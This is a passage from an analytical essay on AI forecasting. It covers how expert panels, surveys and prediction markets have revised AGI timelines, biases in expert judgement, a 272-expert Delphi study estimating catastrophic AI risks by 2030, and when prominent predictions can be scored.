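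Readers can misunderstand what a panel was asked, even when the panel is carefully run. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. The panellists also estimated what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who was certain of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute changed its report's wording after the criticism.

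Forecasts have mostly moved earlier. The Metaculus date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* looked at five groups of experts and found that all of them had shortened their estimates, but that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

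Forecasters who respond fully to new evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that they had been reacting too slowly. Kokotajlo's forecast and the forecast for weakly general AI have moved to later dates, which may mean the run is ending, but these changes are too few to establish that.

### What judgement adds to a trend, and who supplies it

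Extending a trend, such as the one in METR's time horizons, assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue to drive it. Experts can question that assumption. Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement to three questions, which a curve fitted to past models doesn't resolve: whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, how quickly the economy would absorb it, and how much AI will speed up its own development.

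Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 are a small example of what judgement can contribute. He listed the improvements he expected and estimated how much each would add to the scores. He was right that larger models would bring most of the gain on MMLU, but he forgot that developers would also train them on more data. Because he had written down his reasons, he could find the mistake and correct it the following year.

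Expert judgement seems to add more insight than precision. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working at the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal, but any specific date a weak one.

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and people who favour those dates cite the agreement as evidence. But these methods are only partly independent. The people behind them see the same product launches and often read one another's work, so they can all overreact to the same event.

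Experts also tend to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. The evidence comes from a limited set of old predictions, but two of the dates in the table fit the pattern. AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 and the institute's experts in 2026 both gave dates 24 years away. The Metaculus forecasters' date, about six years away, doesn't fit. The same body of research includes an analysis of 95 predictions, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

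Forecasts also depend on who makes them. People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to become AI researchers, which would bias surveys of researchers toward predicting progress that is too fast. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and many may have a technologist's outlook. Company leaders know most about unreleased models, but they also gain when investors believe those models will be powerful. Inside knowledge can be decisive on short-term questions. One participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the institute's tournament, commenting on Steinhardt's 2023 results, said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

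### A panel of 272 experts on harm

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries directly about danger. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

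The experts considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons, and each rated the severity of only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They made these estimates twice, once assuming that nobody would take further precautions against AI risks and once assuming that people would take practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks they rated most severe, with 95% intervals where the study's main text has them.

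| Risk | No further precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Without further precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance even with those precautions.

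These numbers are high, but the threshold for a catastrophe is far below human extinction. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some harms already cost more than that each year. If losses add up over the five years, any harm that costs a little over $20 billion a year would count as catastrophic.

The study collected 24 separate figures, but no estimate of the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. If they would all happen together or not at all, that chance would be 21.5%, the same as for the most likely one. If they were independent, it would be at least 89%. The actual chance depends on how closely the risks are linked, and several of them overlap.

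The sample probably pushed the estimates up. Saeri and colleagues tracked 826 direct invitations and referrals, of which 163 led to a completed survey, and they also let people nominate themselves through a public form. People who worry about AI are more likely to spend time on such a survey, and specialists in a risk may worry about it more than others do. A few very high answers can also raise an average. If nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the average is 14%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more concerned than the wider field, and that the experts have no record as forecasters.

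Smaller groups disagree even more sharply about the worst outcomes. The institute brought together 22 people with opposing views for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This is probably the most useful way to study such a disagreement, because the forecasts themselves may not be settled until 2100.

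### Which forecasts can be scored, and when

The deadlines for some of the boldest predictions are close. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Dario Amodei predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, or by January 2028 at the latest. Both predictions are about capability, unlike Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI-controlled computers, which is too loosely worded to score.

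Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 forecast of smarter-than-human AI covers a much wider range of dates. The table shows when people will be able to judge these forecasts and two others.

| Forecast | When people can judge it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "powerful AI" | Spring 2027 | Agreeing what counts as powerful |
| Amodei's Nobel-level models | January 2028 | Deciding who judges the work |
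| The Delphi panel's catastrophes | September 2030 | Deciding which losses AI caused |
| Hinton's smarter-than-human AI | 2028 to 2043 | Choosing a measure of "smarter" |
| The institute's date for AGI | Any time up to 2100 | A date in the middle of a wide range is never simply right or wrong |

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This forecast can't be scored, because one of these outcomes is almost certain to happen and they attach no probabilities. Governments can still use the range to check whether a plan would work in each case, but it doesn't help them decide which case to spend most on.

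The Delphi study is the best chance to test forecasts of harm on a large scale. Adding up the panel's probabilities gives an expected number of catastrophes, even if the risks are linked. By September 2030, that number is at least two of the 24 without further precautions and about one and a half with practical precautions. If none occurred, that would suggest the experts had overestimated the danger, though less strongly if the risks tend to occur together. Researchers could count deaths and financial losses, but they would need to agree well before 2030 on criteria for attributing them to AI.
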